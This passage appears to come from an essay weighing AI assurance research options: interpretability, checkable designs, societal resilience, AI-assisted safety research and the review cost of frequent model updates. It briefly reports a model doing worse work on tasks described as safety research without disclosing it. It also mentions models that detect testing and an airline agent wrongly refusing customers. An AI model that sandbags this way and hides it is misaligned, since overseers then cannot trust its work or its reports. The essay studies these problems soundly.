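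Lee and colleagues propose that interpretability should count as a form of evaluation once its claims can be proved wrong, hold up when others repeat the work, and predict failures. In one of their examples, a neuron in a translation model could be responding either to doctors or to men. To understand which, researchers have to test the model on sentences about male patients or female doctors.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether looking inside a model finds problems that the same money spent on tests would miss. The specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues ranked checking and applying interpretability methods 47 places above analysing features and circuits. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also moved towards practical work in 2025, and Anthropic's team did so in December 2026. The argument for fundamental work is still that a method nobody can use today may be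 needed for models that can tell whenever they are being tested. Measuring progress over two years would miss that potential value.

### Checking current systems or building checkable ones

Some researchers would rather change how developers build AI than keep inventing tests for opaque networks. Their best argument is that each new model makes earlier test results less relevant, while a design with simple, provable parts could keep its guarantees when the model changes. Critics answer that companies will keep using the most capable models, so research on such designs may protect systems that few people use.

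Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between preventing faults, catching them before they cause harm, and recovering afterwards. They consider prevention infeasible as the main strategy for current AI, but catching faults requires only a clear statement of what counts as a fault. A checkable design can therefore achieve more when more of the job has exact rules.

### Better models or a more resilient society

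Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. On this view, institutions should prepare for failures and misuse instead of relying on developers to make every model safe. The argument is strong where harmful uses are hard to tell from ordinary ones or where anyone can obtain a model, because assurance from one company then protects few people.

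Resilience works less well when harm is irreversible. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it isn't directly suited to systems that are too important to fail, though its methods for detecting near misses could still give early warning. The airline can compensate a customer whom the agent wrongly refused, so a quick appeal process makes that error much less serious. But if the agent leaks a customer's booking details, the airline can't take them back, so preventing leaks deserves more of the assurance budget.

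Someone has to notice even a reversible error before it can be corrected. An appeal process helps only the customers who complain. Random reviews of the agent's decisions can find other mistakes, so spending on measurement can also make an airline more resilient. Song and colleagues include resilience research alongside monitoring for AI systems rather than treating them as alternatives, but a funder still has to decide how much to spend on each.

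### When AI does the research

AI has already made some of these investments cheaper. The second-best verifier in the 2026 competition took two months to build with an AI programming agent, and AI can now write long proofs that a computer checks. Safeguarded AI's change of direction was a bet that this would continue. Tools and proofs benefit most because people can check the result without trusting the AI that produced it.

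Research that requires judgement has benefited less. Models designed evaluations for METR, which found none of them useful. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did worse work when tasks were described as safety research, and it didn't disclose this. Other obstacles have little to do with intelligence. A study of whether explanations help doctors still needs doctors to take part, and an auditor still needs a company's permission to read its records.

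AI could also increase the amount of assessment people need. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every lasting change a system makes to itself as a repair, with new tests and independent checks for important changes. Suppose the airline's staff need five minutes to review each test request, so a test of 3,000 requests takes 250 hours. If faster AI research leads the vendor to replace the model eight times a year instead of four, and the airline repeats the full test each time, review time rises from 1,000 hours a year to 2,000.

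An AI reviewer could check far more requests for the same money, but if it is built on the same model as the agent, it may misread the same letters in the same way. The airline would still have to pay people to check a sample of the reviewer's decisions.
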